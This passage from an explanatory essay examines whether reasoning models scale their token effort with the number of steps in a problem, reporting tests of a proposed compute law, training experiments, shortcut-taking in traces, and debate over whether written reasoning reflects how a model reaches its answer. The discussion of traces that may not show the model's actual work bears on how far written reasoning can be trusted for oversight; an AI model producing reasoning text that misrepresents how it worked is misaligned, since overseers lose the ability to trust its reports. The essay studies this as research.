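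Together, these properties imply the compute law. Let f(n) be the number of tokens a model uses on a question with n steps. A six-step question takes as many tokens as two unrelated three-step questions or three unrelated two-step ones, so f(6) = 2f(3) = 3f(2). Dividing by six gives f(3)/3 = f(2)/2. The same argument works for any two sizes, so the number of tokens per step is constant.

For the first test, the researchers wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and code, each in 30 versions that repeat an update from one to 30 times. One question simulates an enzyme reaction tick by tick. They tested ten open models and measured how closely the ranking of versions by effort matched their ranking by number of steps, where 1 is a perfect match. Nine models scored above 0.96. The tenth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored 0.875 and tended to write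 less on the language questions as the number of steps rose.

These scores offer limited reassurance because they compare only the order. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens for one update and rose steadily to 1,300 for thirty would score 1 while falling far short of the compute law. Thirty updates is also a small number compared with the Apple study, where effort began to fall on puzzles that take a hundred moves or more. A model could therefore pass this test and still cut its effort on the Tower of Hanoi.

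For the second test, the researchers paired 500 mathematics problems from different subjects into 250 combined questions. For each pair, they took the absolute difference between the tokens used on the combined question and the total for its two parts. They then divided the sum of these differences by the total tokens for all the parts. A model that follows the law exactly would score 0. The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53.

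The gap was large for one pair of questions. Answering them separately, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 2,177 tokens on a question about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and always got both right. When it had to answer them together, its accuracy fell to 25%, and it used 732 tokens instead of the expected 5,724, even though it had room for 20,480.

Writing too much raises a score as much as writing too little, so the scores don't show that models generally do too little. Chance also raises the scores. The researchers averaged eight responses per question, and if the lengths of individual responses typically vary by half their average, a model that follows the law perfectly would still score about 0.17. The real deviation is therefore probably smaller than the measured one, though well above zero.

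The effort a model puts into a problem may depend partly on cues unrelated to the number of steps required. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) forced a model to start its reasoning with different words on the same GSM8K questions. Traces beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" were substantially longer than those beginning with "To" or "First", although the questions required the same calculations.

The researchers who proposed the laws also trained models to follow the second property. For each pair of questions, a 14-billion-parameter teacher model answered both questions and their combination eight times each, which gives 512 possible sets of three responses. From the sets with no wrong answers, the researchers kept the one in which the length of the combined response was closest to the total length of the other two. They then trained four smaller models on about 3,900 of these responses and, as a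 control, trained the same models on correct responses picked at random. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics and science problems.

| Model | Before training (%) | Random correct responses (%) | Responses that fit the law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 47.6 | 49.3 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 61.5 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 54.5 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
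| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 |

Training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 5.0 points, but part of that gain came from learning from a stronger model. Based on the control, the law itself accounted for 1.2 to 3.1 points. Training also lowered the smallest model's score on the combined questions from 0.53 to 0.31. On the cookie-and-polynomial pair, that model used 4,300 tokens after training and was right 87.5% of the time.

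This is some of the best evidence that effort is a trainable habit, since only the choice of examples differed between the two groups. A control that matched the average length of the responses would make it stronger, because selecting for additive length may favour longer answers to combined questions, and practice at writing longer answers could account for some of the gain. The researchers also didn't test the trained models on long calculations such as the Tower of Hanoi, so it isn't clear whether the training would stop a model from abandoning one.

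### What a trace can prove

Nyandwi and colleagues found that text-only models answered correctly in 23.1% of the traces with a shortcut and 72.2% of those without one. They warn against attributing this 49-point difference to the shortcuts, because a hard question can lead a model both to skip steps and to get the answer wrong.

Their results for another behaviour show that such a gap can be misleading. Reasoning models that expressed doubt were right 14.5 percentage points less often than those that didn't. But when the researchers had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 questions eight times and compared only answers to the same question, the gap disappeared, because doubt had mainly been a sign of a hard question. They report this comparison for nine behaviours, but not for shortcuts.

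The judge, GPT-4o, also had the correct answer when it labelled each trace. Knowing that an answer is wrong makes a missing step easier to find, so GPT-4o may have labelled shortcuts more readily in wrong answers. The conjecture labels in *OMEGA* may have the same bias because o4-mini also had the correct answer, but every trace there was wrong, so the bias would be the same throughout.

Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, whether the text of a trace has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that the text is closer to "mumblings" that help a model retrieve something similar from its training. His group replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. The essay describes other work in which rows of dots served the same purpose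 as written reasoning, and in which 30 to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Bubeck argues instead that the model reasons as a person would and that anyone can read its reasoning. However, the text OpenAI published for the proof he had in mind was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

For long calculations, the sceptics' evidence is weaker than it sounds. A row of dots cannot carry a running total from one step to the next, because each dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far. Many steps have little effect because they repeat a check the model has already done, which is common in arithmetic traces. When Shan and colleagues erased a model's internal record of the list it had written, its counts collapsed, so the answer in that task depended on the trace. For strings of identical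 letters, however, most of the wrong answers didn't follow from the visible work. Whether a trace is good evidence therefore has to be established for each task.

One way to do this is to give the trace to a second model, the verifier, and see whether it reaches the same answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses such a verifier and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. This supports the view that outcome rewards don't select for the quality of the written reasoning. It doesn't show that models skip calculations, because a model can do the work and record it badly.

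When a model ends a trace with a remark about length, length may not be why it stopped, since the remark could be a phrase it learned to attach to short answers. To find the reason, researchers have to change something and observe the result, as in the training experiments. An easier test would be to delete the remark, insert the next correct move and let the model continue. If it then completed the 511 moves for the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi, it was able to do the work when it stopped. If it soon made an illegal move, it would have failed even without stopping. Nobody seems to have published this test for the Tower of Hanoi.
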